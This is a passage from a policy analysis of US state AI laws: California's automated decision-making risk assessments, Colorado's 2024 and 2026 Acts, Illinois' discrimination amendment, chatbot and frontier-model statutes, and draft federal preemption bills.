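Companies have had to carry out risk assessments since 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Before a company uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, it must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits. It must record the system's purpose, logic and limitations, the data involved, the planned safeguards, and whether the company will use the system. Someone who takes part in deciding whether to use it must approve the assessment.

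The company must then review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a change that makes the risks worse. For processing that began before 2026 and continues, the company has until the end of 2027 to complete its first assessment.

These assessments cover some systems that the rules on notices and opt-outs do not. For example, an employer that tracks warehouse workers by video or location and uses software to rate their performance must do an assessment even if a manager makes every decision about them. A developer that meets the thresholds must also assess its use of personal data to train ADMT for significant decisions. If it supplies such a system to another business, it must give that business the facts needed for its own assessment.

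California, the most populous state, requires assessments for automated decisions about jobs, homes and loans, so states have not given up on them. Its privacy law also protects job applicants, whom Colorado's privacy law leaves out. Colorado dropped assessments but still covers a wide range of systems, whereas California narrowed its range.

But California's assessments are weaker on discrimination. The rules list unlawful discrimination among the harms that a company "may consider". The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted a requirement to identify certain evaluations, policies and training for ADMT, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Measures to prevent unlawful discrimination are now only examples of safeguards. The warehouse company could probably complete its assessment without calculating the 0.6 ratio of women's to men's selection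 rates. Colorado's 2024 Act did not expressly require that calculation either, but its duty of care gave the company more reason to do it.

The agency will learn little from the routine filings because they don't include the assessments' findings. By 1 April 2028, companies must report how many assessments they did in 2026 and 2027 and what kinds of data were involved. An executive must confirm under penalty of perjury that the company did the assessments. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the full reports, which the company must provide within 30 days. This power is useful if they use it regularly, but New York City's experience suggests that they will find few problems if they wait for complaints.

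Many large companies already do similar work for the EU. Littler noted that a GDPR impact assessment covers much of the same information. This overlap weakens the argument that assessments are too expensive for multinational companies, but it does not help a California lender that has never done business in Europe.

### Discrimination law, chatbots and powerful models

In 2024, Illinois legislators passed House Bill 3773, which amended the state's discrimination law, the Human Rights Act, instead of creating a separate system for high-risk AI. Since 1 January 2026, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion or dismissal. They also may not use postal codes as a proxy for such groups, and must tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. Unlike Texas, Illinois does not require proof of intent, so the rejected women in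 the warehouse example would have a plausible claim. Employers don't have to check their AI for discrimination in advance, but the risk of losing such a case gives them a reason to.

Chatbot laws usually deal with harm to children and people in crisis. Colorado's House Bill 26-1263 covers minors' data, sexually explicit content, suicide prevention and tools for parents, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a legislative staff summary of the 2026 session (Vivek, 2026). Colorado also passed laws that year on the use of AI in psychotherapy and in insurers' reviews of whether treatment is needed. Governor Polis vetoed another narrow bill, which would have restricted the use of surveillance data to set individual prices and wages.

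A third group of laws covers developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and starts on 1 January 2027, according to Sneider's *The AI Regulatory Preparation Roadmap* (2026). Illinois passed its own frontier-model law in 2026.

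Frontier-model laws are also risk-based, but they rank models by power rather than by the decisions people use them for. California's threshold would cover a frontier model used only for recipes but not a small model used to reject job applicants. The EU AI Act uses both criteria. Other states have now enacted duties for some of the developers that Colorado dropped from its 2024 bill, though mostly to prevent disasters rather than discrimination.

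### How many broad bills there have been

State AI laws have multiplied, but the usual totals don't show how many resemble Colorado's 2024 Act. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. Those figures include AI-related laws of every kind, so a rule on political deepfakes counts as much as a law covering hiring, housing and loans.

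Broad high-risk bills have been much less successful. The three prominent bills of 2025, in Virginia, Texas and Connecticut, did not become law, and in 2026 Colorado repealed the only general high-risk law a state had enacted.

Migineishvili and colleagues also found official AI committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published reports. The reports consistently emphasized AI's benefits over its risks, which they often discussed only briefly. This emphasis may help explain why few states require companies to look for harm in advance, though a committee's report does not determine how legislators vote.

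### Whether Congress could override these laws

Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but its members have since drafted narrower proposals to override those laws. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would require audits of leading AI companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's involvement. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

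The proposed override covered only state laws on AI development, though some headlines made it sound broader. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quoted a ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also described it as limited to development. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described it as covering state AI laws in general.

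Most of Colorado's 2026 Act would probably survive that wording. A landlord's duty to explain a refusal regulates the use of a system rather than its development. Developers' duties are more vulnerable because they include describing training data, but they govern what a seller tells its customers and apply only to products meant for consequential decisions. The 2024 Act would have been easier to attack because its duty of care could have led developers to change their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be most at risk.

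By September, senators were working on a different proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Its effect on Colorado would depend on which state laws it overrode. An override limited to model safety might leave notices to tenants and job applicants alone, while one covering every state law about AI could end them without a similar replacement. A federal duty of care would help rejected applicants only if it covered discrimination as well as dangerous models.

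These are two of many proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. Neither override has become law, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado and California requirements to start on 1 January. Companies would take a considerable risk by delaying their preparations in the hope that Congress would act first.

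### Colorado as a model or a warning

Lawyers who advise companies disagree about how much influence Colorado will have. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog for the financial industry, expected Colorado's rules to drive AI policy more generally because they cover data that California exempts. That is plausible for a national lender. If it has to build a process for explaining refusals in Colorado, it may find it simpler to use that process everywhere, even where state law doesn't require it.

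VanDruff and colleagues thought California was the state most likely to lead other states. They saw transparency, documentation, human review and consumer rights as common to Colorado, Connecticut and California, and advised companies to build their compliance around them. A company that followed only this advice could miss the risk assessments California requires.

Many business groups see the 2024 Act as a warning against broad duties and its replacement as only a partial improvement, as the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to the draft rules show. Davis Polk wrote that the replacement omits many of the 2024 Act's "most controversial elements", including impact assessments and the duty of care. Legislators elsewhere who want a bill that business groups will tolerate can use this list to decide what to leave out.

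Legislators could also cite the 2026 Act as proof that business and consumer groups can agree on a bill. Consumer advocates have more reason for caution, because the disclosure-based bill that many of them supported in August 2025 included joint liability, which the 2026 Act does not create. Another state that copied the Act would therefore adopt only one side of that compromise.

Some scholars doubt that the risk-based model is worth saving in its usual form. Kaminski, as summarized by Migineishvili and colleagues, argues that regulating risk in advance can mean assuming that companies will adopt a technology despite its harms, or overlooking harms that are hard to measure. In the warehouse example, an assessment could find the gap between men's and women's selection rates, and the company could fix it, without anyone asking whether software should reject 790 people whose applications nobody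 has read. California's opt-out comes closer to raising that question, but employers can avoid offering it for many hiring tools.
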